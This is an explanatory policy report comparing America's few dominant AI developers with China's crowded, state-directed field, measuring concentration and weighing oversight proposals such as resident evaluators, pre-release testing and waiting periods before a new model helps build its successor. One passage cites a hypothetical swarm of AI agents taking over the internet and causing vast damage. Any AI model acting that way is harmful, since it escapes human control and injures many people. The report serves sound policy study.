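# US corporate-led and Chinese competitive AI development compared: what each means for regulation

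## What the two models of AI development are

The United States and China are the two main centres of AI development. In the United States, a few very large companies build the leading systems and largely set their own direction. In China, more companies compete to build them, and the state plans the sector, invests in it, registers its public-facing services and limits what they may do. *China's AI Policies*, a 2026 draft report by Jernite, Chen and colleagues, traces the American pattern to "a few dominant commercial actors" and the Chinese one to decades of government-led industrial policy. There is disagreement over which arrangement leaves regulators better able to oversee AI.

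### Models, compute and open weights

An AI model is a program that its makers train instead of writing line by line. They feed it large amounts of data and adjust its internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until it does well at tasks such as answering questions or writing code. A developer is an organisation that trains models, so a hospital that only runs another company's chatbot is a user.

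A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability reached so far. A model can therefore stop being a frontier model without changing, as newer ones surpass it, which makes the term awkward to write into law. A US executive order of June 2026 concerns "covered frontier models" but contains no public definition of them, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). A model comes under the order if its cyber capabilities cross a classified threshold.

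Compute is the processing power needed to train or run a model. It comes from thousands of specialised chips in data centres, and is very expensive for the most advanced models. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* puts the AI spending that Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have announced for 2026 at $650 billion. Chinese developers have much less compute because they have less money, the US government restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and Beijing limits chip imports to favour its own manufacturers.

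After training a model, a developer can keep it closed by holding the weights on its own servers and selling access through an app or API. Or it can release open weights, which others can download, run and alter. Many writers call this "open source". Most of the top American models are closed and most of the leading Chinese ones are open, as Brookings notes, though Google and OpenAI also release smaller open models. This matters to regulators because a company can switch off a closed model for everyone, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have already copied.

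Overseeing AI development involves knowing what companies are building, testing it, setting conditions on its release or use, and stopping it if necessary. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) compares this with the work of the US road safety agency, which crash-tests cars, publishes its findings and sets national standards. A car regulator can buy a finished car and crash it, but a frontier model exists only on its developer's computers until the developer gives someone else access. Knowing what is being built and testing it therefore depend on what the company provides or what the law can compel it to provide.

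### The developers

Three of the main American developers began as AI companies: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; and xAI, Elon Musk's AI venture. The others were large technology companies first. Google runs the dominant search engine, Meta owns Facebook and Instagram, Amazon combines online retail with a vast cloud business (renting out computers), and Nvidia designs the chips most of its rivals depend on. Microsoft, a software and cloud company, also trains models but has mattered more as an investor in OpenAI. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, treats the frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Even these three are not entirely separate. Jernite and colleagues describe how the big cloud companies have invested in OpenAI and Anthropic, often with computing credits instead of cash.

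The Chinese field is harder to summarise. Some of its members are giants of the consumer internet:

- Alibaba, an online retailer with a large cloud business, makes the Qwen models.
- Tencent owns WeChat, the messaging app that nearly everyone in China uses.
- ByteDance owns TikTok and makes the Doubao chatbot.
- Baidu runs a search engine.
- Meituan delivers food.

Huawei makes telecommunications equipment and AI chips, and Xiaomi makes phones and household goods. SenseTime and iFlytek are older AI companies that became known for facial and speech recognition. DeepSeek, whose R1 model startled Western investors in early 2025, grew out of a hedge fund, and Z.ai came out of Tsinghua University. Moonshot AI, MiniMax, StepFun and Baichuan are start-ups. The Information's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* likens the newer entrants to Apple, DoorDash and the games company Epic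 all deciding to train language models from scratch.

China probably does have more competitive AI companies than the United States, but the difference is smaller than Gul's three American champions against "dozens" of Chinese companies. Part of that contrast comes from counting the two countries by different standards. The three are the companies competing for the very top, while the dozens include any Chinese company that maintains a family of competitive models. By the second standard, Gul's own American list has at least seven. The United States also has many universities, non-profits and small companies that publish models and tools, which Jernite and colleagues distinguish from the concentrated commercial layer.

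### The authorities

No single federal agency regulates AI in the United States. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) argues that Congress should create one, and that the government has been making do with laws written for other purposes and industries.

The Commerce Department comes nearest to the role. It houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models by voluntary agreement with developers. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. ABC News reported in November 2026 that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to the White House. In September, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*),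 and CAISI is now formally the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The Commerce Secretary had already invited two White House officials to help run the centre, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed another outlet's report.

Commerce also has a much stronger tool in export controls, the law on what may leave the country. In June 2026 it used them to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks after informal talks. Under the June executive order, the National Security Agency, the electronic intelligence service, sets the classified standard for covered frontier models and decides which models meet it. Developers who choose to take part then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before first releasing them to selected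 partners. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House finalised its voluntary testing framework in August without publishing it.

The Federal Trade Commission polices unfair and deceptive business practices and shares the enforcement of competition law with the Justice Department. It has no AI-specific statute, but it has examined partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers. The states have moved faster than Congress. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups these laws under transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois will also require independent audits. Courts decide much of the rest, because American regulators and private parties often have to sue to get what they want. In September 2026,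 a federal judge refused to break up Google's advertising technology business, and Florida was seeking to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

China's lead regulator of AI services, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), started out managing online content. It extended its reach to cybersecurity, data and algorithms during the government's crackdown on technology companies between 2020 and 2022, according to *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025).

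Several other government bodies shape AI policy alongside the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The Ministry of Science and Technology coordinated the national AI plan of 2017 but later lost influence to the CAC. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology promotes the sector, and in January 2025 it joined the finance ministry in setting up an AI investment fund of 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion). The Ministry of Commerce handles foreign trade, including controls on technology exports. The State Administration for Market Regulation enforces competition law. The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning body, has pressed for rules that do less damage to growth. Seven bodies signed China's July 2023 rules on generative AI, with the CAC first and the planning commission second. Singer and Sheehan treat the order of signatures as a partial measure of bureaucratic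 influence.

Chinese local governments have less legal independence than American states, because any local regulation that contradicts national law is invalid, but they still have considerable practical power. Provinces and cities subsidise AI companies and compete to attract them, and authorities in Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, reportedly screen investors before they can meet the company's leaders. A local official may therefore be both promoting and overseeing a developer.

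### Rules before release and rules after harm

An ex ante rule is one that a company must meet before it releases a product. Under China's 2023 measures on generative AI, for example, a company must register with the CAC, a process known as filing, before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public. An ex post rule takes effect after harm has occurred. For example, *The New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement after the company had trained its models and put them on sale, alleging that it had copied the newspaper's articles to do so. A court must decide whether that was lawful.

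A regulator can write an ex ante rule only for dangers it has thought of, and a careless rule delays harmless products along with harmful ones. Ex post enforcement needs a victim who can identify the culprit, and it suits damage that money can repair. Jernite and colleagues associate China with ex ante rules and the United States with ex post enforcement, which is right as a matter of emphasis, but both countries use both. China's market regulator fined Alibaba $2.8 billion in 2021 for monopolistic practices the company had already engaged in, while California and New York make the largest developers publish safety frameworks whether or not anything has gone wrong.

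### Two differences at once

The United States and China differ both in how many firms can build strong models and in how much power the state has over them, so if one government oversees AI better, the structure of its industry may not be the reason. If Chinese officials know more about new models before release, the filing rule might explain that by itself, and it might work even better with three firms than with thirty. If Washington can halt a model within days, that could be because there are so few companies to deal with, or because export control law is unusually strong.

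The two differences also influence each other. Jernite and colleagues cite work by Allan and Nahm on green industry, which found that governments tend to let industry lead when the technology is uncertain and a few global leaders dominate the market. China has also used competition policy to try to stop any one company from controlling a sector. With only two countries to compare, the effects of the two differences are hard to separate, but looking at changes within each country partly helps. The Chinese state tightened its control over technology companies after 2020 and loosened it after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and many firms were competing throughout. The US government went from voluntary commitments to forcing a suspension in June 2026, while the country's leading developers remained few.

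State direction means that the government steers firms through plans, funding, ownership and permissions, in addition to general law. The table shows it alongside the number of firms.

| | Weak state direction | Strong state direction |
|---|---|---|
| **Few firms** | Private companies lead and the state bargains with them. *United States, provisionally* | The state steers a few national champions, as with China's state-owned mobile networks |
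| **Many firms** | Many independent groups build what they like, as in American open-source research | Companies compete within limits and plans that the state sets. *China, provisionally* |

Neither country fits its model neatly. China also has giant companies, and some of them reach into more of daily life than any American company does. Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, prefers the term "managed pluralism" and quotes an official slogan: "The government builds the stage, enterprises put on the show." The US government also intervenes in the industry. It has suspended a company's newest models and taken a one-tenth stake in the chipmaker Intel. Strong state direction does not necessarily mean strong oversight. A ministry that has invested in a developer can ask questions as an investor, but it also has a reason to want the developer to do well.

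There are three views on what the two models mean for regulators. The first is that a few large developers are easier to oversee, because a government that can oversee two or three companies can oversee most frontier AI development. Critics of corporate power disagree, arguing that such companies are rich and opaque enough to bend regulators to their own interests, which is known as regulatory capture. The third view is that a state can govern a crowded industry well if it registers the firms, directs investment among them and controls their access to the public.

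## How concentrated each industry is when measured

Market concentration measures how much of a market a few firms hold. No single figure covers AI, because chips, rented computing power, models and consumer apps are separate markets with different leaders. China is much less concentrated than the United States in some of these markets and about as concentrated in others.

### AI companies' share of the stock market

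The broadest comparison is in the September appendix to the 2026 draft by Jernite and colleagues, which estimates AI companies' share of each country's stock market. It adds up the market values, taken from a public ranking on 9 and 10 September 2026, of companies with a large stake in AI chips, cloud computing, data-centre equipment, consumer platforms or large models. Thirteen such companies made up 37.8% of the value of all listed companies in the United States, while 14 made up 20.7% in China.

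Some of the most valuable developers do not trade on either market, so Jernite and colleagues also calculated the shares with them included at their latest known valuations. Adding OpenAI, Anthropic and the data company Databricks raises the American share to 39.4%. Adding ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai (which trades only in Hong Kong) and the payments company Ant Group raises the Chinese share to 25.8%.

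The gap remains under most changes of method. Huawei has no reliable market price, but even valuing it at $300 billion would raise China's share only to 27.5%. The draft's text excludes the state-owned carrier China Mobile, but its table includes it. Removing it would lower China's listed share from 20.7% to 18.8%. Some of the private valuations are already out of date. Jernite and colleagues put ByteDance at $550 billion, but the company later planned to buy back shares at a valuation of about $400 billion, according to The Information's *ByteDance to Buy Back Shares at $400 Billion Valuation*. DeepSeek and Moonshot have become more valuable, and with all three valuations updated, China's share is still about 25%.

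A more serious problem is that this measure shows how much of a stock market depends on AI, not how few companies hold the AI industry. A country with hundreds of equal AI companies could score higher than a country with one AI monopolist. The top three companies hold 47% of the value in the American group of listed companies (Nvidia, Apple and Alphabet) and 59% in the Chinese group (the memory-chip maker CXMT, Tencent and Alibaba). The method also counts each company's entire value, so Apple's phones and China Mobile's phone network both count as AI. Prices also swing widely. Z.ai, for example, lost more than half its value between its July peak and September. The 37.8% is better evidence of how exposed American investors are to AI companies, which gives Washington a reason to treat those companies gently.

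### Chips and cloud computing

The chip industry is concentrated in both countries. Nvidia was worth $5.3 trillion in September, more than six times its American rival AMD. Chinese companies have traditionally spent 50 to 75% of their capital budgets on foreign chips, according to Goldman Sachs, though they are now shifting towards domestic ones. Chinese suppliers can also have pricing power. *China's AI startups can match the U.S.'s models* (Yap, 2026) reports that CXMT raised its memory prices for months and refused when Huawei, one of its largest customers, asked for relief. CXMT could do that only because its customers had no better option, but the reason could be a general memory shortage rather than a lack of rivals.

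Cloud computing allows a more exact test, because Jernite and colleagues collected market shares for it. The standard measure is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all the firms' market shares in percent:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, while ten equal firms score 10 × 10², or 1,000. Squaring the market shares gives large firms extra weight, so a market with one giant and many small rivals scores higher than a market of medium-sized firms. The 2023 US merger guidelines class a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

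Among cloud providers based in the United States, Amazon took 39.0% of the revenue in the second quarter of 2025, Microsoft 26.0% and Google 16.9%. The squares of these shares are 1,518, 674 and 285. Eight smaller providers, led by Oracle with 3.9%, add 37, for a total of about 2,515, close to the 2,500 that four equal firms would score.

In China's public cloud market, Alibaba held 26.8%, Huawei 12.9%, China Telecom 12.3%, China Mobile 9.4% and Tencent 7.9%. The squares of these shares add up to about 1,190. Other firms held the remaining 30.7%. If none was larger than Tencent, the squares of their shares add at most 236, so the Herfindahl-Hirschman index is between about 1,190 and 1,420. A market split equally among seven or eight firms would have roughly the same index.

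By these figures, American cloud computing is about twice as concentrated as Chinese. However, the two figures cover different kinds of market. The American one takes worldwide sales and removes the foreign providers, while the Chinese one covers sales in China. The result changes a good deal with the boundary:

| Market | HHI |
|---|---|
| US-based providers, worldwide sales | about 2,515 |
| Chinese-based providers, worldwide sales | about 1,940 to 2,230 |
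| AI cloud services in China | about 1,760 to 1,890 |
| All providers, worldwide sales | about 1,520 |
| Public cloud services in China | about 1,190 to 1,420 |

Most of the difference disappears when Chinese providers are measured the same way as American ones. Six of them appear in the worldwide figures, with Alibaba at 4% of global sales, Tencent and Huawei at 2% each, and Baidu, China Telecom and China Unicom at about 1% each. Recalculated as shares of the six companies' combined sales, these figures give an index of about 2,230. China Mobile is missing from the worldwide list, and adding it at 1% would lower the index to about 1,940. Both results are rough because the shares are rounded to whole percentages, but both are well above 1,190.

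AI cloud services, the part of the cloud market that matters most for training and running models, are more concentrated in China than cloud computing as a whole. Alibaba has 35.8% of the Chinese AI cloud market, ByteDance 14.8%, Huawei 13.1%, Tencent 7% and Baidu 6.1%. The concentration index estimated from these shares falls in a range that includes the US threshold for a highly concentrated market. This report has no comparable figure for the US.

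The Chinese state controls both China Telecom and China Mobile. Counting them as one company with 21.7% of the public cloud market would add about 230 points to the index. Whether they should be counted this way depends on how hard they compete with each other.

China's data centres have many owners. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) tracks more than 1,000 facilities belonging to over 60 operators. But one large cloud company leases a fifth of the national capacity.

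### Who trains the large models

The two countries differ most in how many organisations train large models. In September 2026, Jernite and colleagues searched Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, for models with at least 250 billion parameters that developers had uploaded since the start of 2025. After removing copies and adaptations of other developers' work, they counted 15 organisations in China, 4 in the United States and 8 elsewhere. The American organisations were Meta, Nvidia and two start-ups, Thinking Machines Lab and Arcee AI.

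The count omits OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI because Jernite and colleagues treat them as closed developers at this scale, assuming that each sells access to a model above 500 billion parameters without releasing its weights. Adding the four brings the American total to eight and reduces the Chinese lead from nearly four to one to about two to one. Jernite and colleagues do not add closed developers from other countries, so they leave out ByteDance, whose Doubao chatbot has 345 million monthly users. Including it would bring the Chinese total to sixteen, which is probably fairer. The count also gives equal weight to every organisation, however few people use its models.

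Despite the number of Chinese developers, two of them earn most of the revenue. *Examining China’s AI Financing*, a September 2026 study by the American research firm Rhodium Group, estimates what Chinese developers earn from their models. *美国智库替中国AI算了一笔账，发现了一些有意思的洞见……* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reports the breakdown. Chinese models bring in about $10.7 billion a year, of which ByteDance earns about $4 billion, Alibaba $2.4 billion, Moonshot $1 billion, MiniMax $0.8 billion and DeepSeek $0.5 billion. ByteDance and Alibaba therefore earn 60% between them, and the index for the whole group is at least 2,070.

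Model revenue is probably more concentrated in the United States than in China, though it is highly concentrated in both. OpenAI earns about $40 billion a year and Anthropic $65 billion. Calculating the American index would require figures for Google and the other developers, but it would fall below China's 2,070 only if they earned more than $60 billion in total, divided among many firms, which seems unlikely. The shares for both countries are based on developers' worldwide revenue. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* reports that a growing part of Chinese developers' revenue comes from abroad.

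### Who files models in China, and where

China's filing records cover far more than the developers of the largest models. In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian analysed more than 6,000 filings of generative AI models and algorithms up to November 2025. Private companies have led every year since 2023, both in developing models and in applying existing ones. They include technology giants such as Alibaba, the education company TAL, and Tesla.

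State-owned companies have become more active but remain well behind. The computer maker Inspur had filed seven models, China Telecom five and China Mobile three. Universities and local governments mostly build specialised models, such as Tongji University's CivilGPT for civil engineers. Qian concludes that private competition drives the industry more than central planning does.

The filings are also concentrated in a few places. Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong, Jiangsu and Zhejiang account for over 80% of development and deployment, and the top three for over 60%. These are rich regions with many engineers, and their local governments pay companies to file.

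A company has to file even if the chatbot it offers the public runs on someone else's model, and large companies file many times, so the 6,000 filings do not represent 6,000 developers. DeepSeek's whole series of models, though, appears as one entry. The records are good evidence that private companies lead and that they cluster in a few regions, but weak evidence of how many companies could train a frontier model.

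Many small companies also disappear quickly. About 80,000 Chinese AI companies dissolved or deregistered within two years, according to ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, which attributes much of this to the state's habit of funding many young companies in industries it considers strategic. Any one year's count of Chinese AI companies will therefore include many that do not last.

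### The size of the Chinese companies

The leading Chinese developers are large. ByteDance had revenue of about $120 billion in the first half of 2026, slightly more than Meta's $117 billion. Alibaba had $75 billion and Tencent $59 billion, according to 虎嗅网's *字节，已经是最大的互联网公司* (2026). The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending* reported that ByteDance made a net profit of $20 billion in those six months, down from a year earlier because of AI spending.

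Their hold on consumer apps is even stronger. ByteDance's apps take up 40% of the time people in China spend in the 50 most popular apps, and Tencent's 29%. Those two shares alone put the Herfindahl-Hirschman index at 2,441 at least.

Such an audience helps a company spread its AI products, and profits from older businesses pay for them. More than 200 million people use ByteDance's chatbot, Doubao, every day, but it earns less than 1 million yuan ($150,000) a day. A start-up could not give away a chatbot on that scale for long, but ByteDance also owns Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, which earns an estimated 1 billion yuan a day from advertising.

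The newcomers from other industries that The Information described are also large. Meituan was worth $57 billion in September 2026 and Xiaomi $90 billion. Both have published models with more than 500 billion parameters, as has Xiaohongshu, the social media company known abroad as Rednote.

Moonshot and DeepSeek are more like typical start-ups, but they have become very valuable. Investors valued Moonshot at $30 billion in July (Jiang, *China's Moonshot AI accelerates fundraising push ahead of planned IPO*, 2026). By October its valuation was $50 billion, and it was planning to list its shares in Hong Kong in early 2027 (Euronews, *Moonshot AI eyes Hong Kong IPO in early 2027*, 2026).

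DeepSeek raised about 51 billion yuan ($7.6 billion) in June 2026, including about 20 billion from its founder, Liang Wenfeng. A second round in the autumn reportedly brought in 105.5 billion yuan ($15.7 billion). The round valued DeepSeek at about $91.7 billion and was the largest venture financing any Chinese AI company had secured, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*.

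Much of this money came from competitors. Tencent invested in both of DeepSeek's rounds, and Meituan and Xiaohongshu joined the second. Alibaba, Tencent, Meituan and China Mobile have all invested in Moonshot, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). Alibaba also owns about a third of Ant Group. The count of 15 Chinese organisations with very large open models therefore overstates their independence. OpenAI and Anthropic have similar ties to the American cloud companies.

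These stakes do not necessarily bring control. *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026), published in DeepSeek's home city, reports that outside investors in the company's second funding round have no votes, and that in the first round only the national AI investment fund was outside that arrangement. DeepSeek is partly state-owned, as Asia Society says, but the individual holdings are small. China Mobile, for example, supplied about 7.7% of the money in a partnership that owns 17.3% of DeepSeek, which gives it roughly 1.3% of the company.

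### How chips and money shaped the Chinese industry

Rhodium Group surveyed 13 Chinese companies and expects China's spending on AI infrastructure to double in 2026 to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion). It estimates American data-centre investment at around $800 billion and puts China's build-out at 15 to 20% of the American level. The credit-rating agency Moody's similarly forecasts over $785 billion for the six largest American cloud companies and $140 billion to $165 billion for China's leading technology companies (Caixin Global, 2026). The gap has narrowed since 2025, when American companies invested about ten times as much in data centres, according to a Rhodium estimate cited by BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies.

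American export controls explain part of the difference, and they have affected Chinese companies unequally. Tencent's investment declined in 2025 because it had trouble getting AI chips. Alibaba was better placed because it can produce its own chips and has more access to data centres abroad. ByteDance raised its planned 2026 investment by at least 25% and set aside more of it for domestic chips (Feng, 2026, *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom*).

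China's chip supply improved in 2026 as SMIC, its main chip manufacturer, increased production and Nvidia began shipping H200 chips there in August. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) reports that Washington moved in November to stop Chinese companies from renting Nvidia chips in data centres abroad.

Logan Wright, co-author of the Rhodium study, expects money to limit Chinese AI more than chips in the long run. Private investment in Chinese AI was $12.4 billion in 2025, compared with $285.9 billion in the United States. Liang said of DeepSeek, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models."

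Even China's big technology companies are short of cash. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together had 170 billion yuan left after investment in 2025, but spent 16 billion yuan more than they brought in during the first half of 2026. American companies are also short of cash and have responded by selling bonds. Chinese companies rely more on bank loans and on selling shares, which is harder in a falling market. The STAR 50, an index of Chinese technology shares, fell 43% between late July and November. Rhodium expects the state to keep its investment focused on chips, so state money is unlikely to cover model developers' shortfall.

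A shortage of compute probably helped keep the Chinese field crowded. No company could buy enough to leave the others behind, and the shortage pushed developers towards training methods that used less compute. Many of them published their models, which made it easier for a latecomer such as Meituan to catch up. China's competition policy also encouraged a crowded field, and the available evidence does not show whether the policy or the shortage mattered more.

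Scarcity can also reduce the number of competitors. Start-ups that cannot afford their own data centres depend on the giants for computing power and often for investment. Chinese AI start-ups closed 1,013 venture deals worth $10.5 billion in 2025 and 286 worth $9.1 billion in the first part of 2026, according to PitchBook's *Where Capital Is Flowing in China's AI Market* (2026). The average deal value tripled, which suggests that investors were backing fewer companies with more money each.

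### What is true in the contrast

More organisations train very large models in China than in the United States, by about two to one once the closed American developers are included. Most of the Chinese organisations are private companies. AI companies make up a much larger part of the stock market in the United States than in China. Ordinary cloud computing inside China has no equivalent of the combined 82% share that Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold among American providers.

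The main competitors in China's AI industry are some of the country's largest companies, along with start-ups in which those companies often own shares, rather than small, independent firms. Consumer apps, model revenue and AI cloud services are each concentrated among a few companies.

How much the two countries differ for a regulator therefore depends on which part of the industry a rule covers. A rule for developers of very large models would cover about eight organisations in the United States and about sixteen in China. A rule for cloud providers would cover most of the market in either country by applying to a handful of companies. In China, five companies hold 77% of the market for AI cloud services.

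## The case that a few large developers are easier to oversee

About eight American organisations train very large models, few enough for a government to know each one well. Officials can learn who runs each company's safety team, place staff in its offices and call in its chief executive. The case for concentration also rests on the size of the companies' data centres, their ability to pay, and the chance that so few leaders could agree on a common pace.

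### How many inspectors a regulator needs

Suppose that a team of ten inspectors needs a month to test one model, so it can test 12 a year. Six developers that each release four models a year produce 24 models, which takes two teams, or 20 inspectors. Sixty developers working at the same rate produce 240 models, which takes 20 teams, or 200 inspectors. As a formula:

inspectors = 10 × (developers × releases per year) ÷ 12

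If each inspector costs $300,000 a year (an assumed figure for pay, equipment and overheads), 20 would cost $6 million a year. CAISI could just about afford that on its $10 million budget, but not the $60 million that 200 would cost. Recruiting inspectors could be harder than funding them, because AI companies want to hire the same people.

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology argues that requiring developers to pass a test before release works only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. The institute counts roughly five frontier developers and suggests that, with so few, the government could do the testing itself, perhaps faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors.

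However, a regulator doesn't have to test everything. With sixty developers, it could test only the models from the six most capable and still need just 20 inspectors, provided it could tell in advance which six those were. Developers' own reports would help, but a regulator that wanted to check for itself might give every model a three-day screening. Screening 240 models would take another 20 inspectors, bringing the total to 40, still far below the 200 needed to test everything.

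The reply also depends on the most dangerous models being the most generally capable, which is usually but not always true. A small model trained on biological data could help someone design a pathogen even if it were mediocre at everything else.

The case also depends on the leaders staying well ahead. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". If the followers are that close, a model that ranks tenth today may have the same abilities that worried the regulator in last year's best model. The regulator should therefore judge models against a fixed level of danger rather than by rank, and the number of developers past any fixed level tends to grow. If 20 of the 60 developers passed it within a year, they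 would release 80 models, which would take seven teams to test.

The actual gap between the United States and China is also much smaller than six developers against sixty. The United States has about eight developers of very large models, and China has about sixteen. If each made four releases, the American regulator would need three teams and the Chinese regulator six. Either government could afford six teams, or 60 inspectors. China's workload would become heavy only if its regulator also had to test smaller models, or the many products that companies build by adapting other companies' models.

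### Data centres that are hard to hide

Training a frontier model can take a hundred thousand chips or more. If each draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, 100,000 chips need 140 megawatts, about as much as 100,000 American homes use on average. A site that size needs a large grid connection, its own substation and a lot of cooling equipment. Power companies and planning offices have records of such sites, and anyone can see them in satellite photographs. A regulator can therefore list most of the places where a company could train such a model without relying on the company to disclose them.

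This would be just as true if sixty companies owned the data centres. Everlyn and colleagues tracked the facilities of about sixty operators in China. Concentration helps more with the next step, finding out who is using the chips. When a company trains models in its own data centre, regulators can identify the developer from the building. A start-up that rents part of a shared data centre, perhaps in another country, is much harder to identify.

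A regulator could get around this by asking cloud companies for their customer records. AI cloud services in China are so concentrated that even its many developers depend on a few providers.

A photograph does not show whether a developer is using the chips to train a new model or to answer customers' questions, let alone whether the new model is dangerous. A site's size is a good clue to frontier training only while that training needs huge sites. A developer that learned to train the same model with a tenth of the chips would need 14 megawatts, which an ordinary commercial data centre can supply.

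### Companies that can afford to comply and to pay damages

Safety work takes people away from other work. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff from its main research teams to safety and security in 2026, and that more than 100 others are now following. The company also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. A start-up with 100 employees could not do this even if it wanted to.

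Large companies also have more to lose in court. A company cannot pay more than it owns, so the damages it should expect to pay are:

expected damages = chance of harm × the smaller of the harm and the company's assets

If a large company has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of harm and could pay in full, it should expect to lose $100 million on average. A small company with the same risk but only $50 million in assets should expect to lose $500,000. A $5 million safeguard that halved the risk would save the large company $50 million and the small one $250,000, so only the large company has a financial reason to buy it. A law could narrow this gap by making small developers carry insurance, since the insurer would then want them to have the safeguard.

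Liability is an important part of several current proposals. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that liability for severe harms is what would give a developer's other duties consequences. Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause through a lack of reasonable care, even when they have complied with AI regulation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him on this and agrees, but both think liability alone is not enough.

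A $10 billion judgment would hurt OpenAI or Anthropic but not necessarily destroy it, because each company earns several times that much a year. The disasters that most worry people in the industry are larger. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives the example of a swarm of AI agents that takes over the internet and does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. No developer could pay for that out of revenue, and money cannot make up for mass deaths.

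The ability to pay for damage depends on a company's size, and China also has companies that could pay for a lot of it, such as ByteDance. Limited ability to pay is a reason to worry about very small developers more than a reason to prefer the American industry. Expensive rules can also protect large companies from new rivals, which is part of the charge of regulatory capture.

### What Amodei and members of Congress propose

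The current American proposals would all be easier to run with a short list of companies. In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, the outline for a federal law has five parts:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or to use one internally.
- Government agencies or outside organisations would test the models and audit the companies.
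- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's.
- Companies would have to wait before using a new frontier model to help build its successors.
- The government would be able to hold back the pace of development, including by blocking risky training.

Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. The arrangement suits a concentrated industry particularly well because the number of evaluators depends on the number of companies. Placing ten evaluators in each company takes 60 people for six companies and 600 for sixty, even if most of the sixty release nothing that year.

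The waiting period is a response to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human help. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted one of 14 days.

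A developer that trained four frontier models a year would have a new one about every 91 days. If it had to wait 90 days before using each new model for AI research, it would nearly always be using its second-best model. With a 14-day wait, it could use its best model about 85% of the time. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day offer inadequate.

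Members of Congress have made three proposals. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, and none has passed.

The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bill led by Republican Jay Obernolte, with Democrat Lori Trahan among its sponsors. Its requirements, tiered by developer size, included independent audits, incident reports and risk management plans. Scott Franklin, another sponsor, said it focused on a "handful of companies" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, wrote that the July bill would have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reporting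 and risk disclosure for frontier models. Trahan has since revised the bill to leave stronger state laws in place. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, which has no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent organisations to check the models.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act in December. It would create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would again do the checking. Schiff (2026), *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, had already called for independent monitors inside AI companies.

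The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, goes furthest. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before anyone used them, even internally. CAISI could limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, or how much it puts into building them, and could require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not start for 18 months.

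| Proposal | Companies covered | What they must do | What the government could block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's plan | Frontier developers | Assess risks, accept outside tests and resident evaluators, wait before using a new model to build the next | Risky training |
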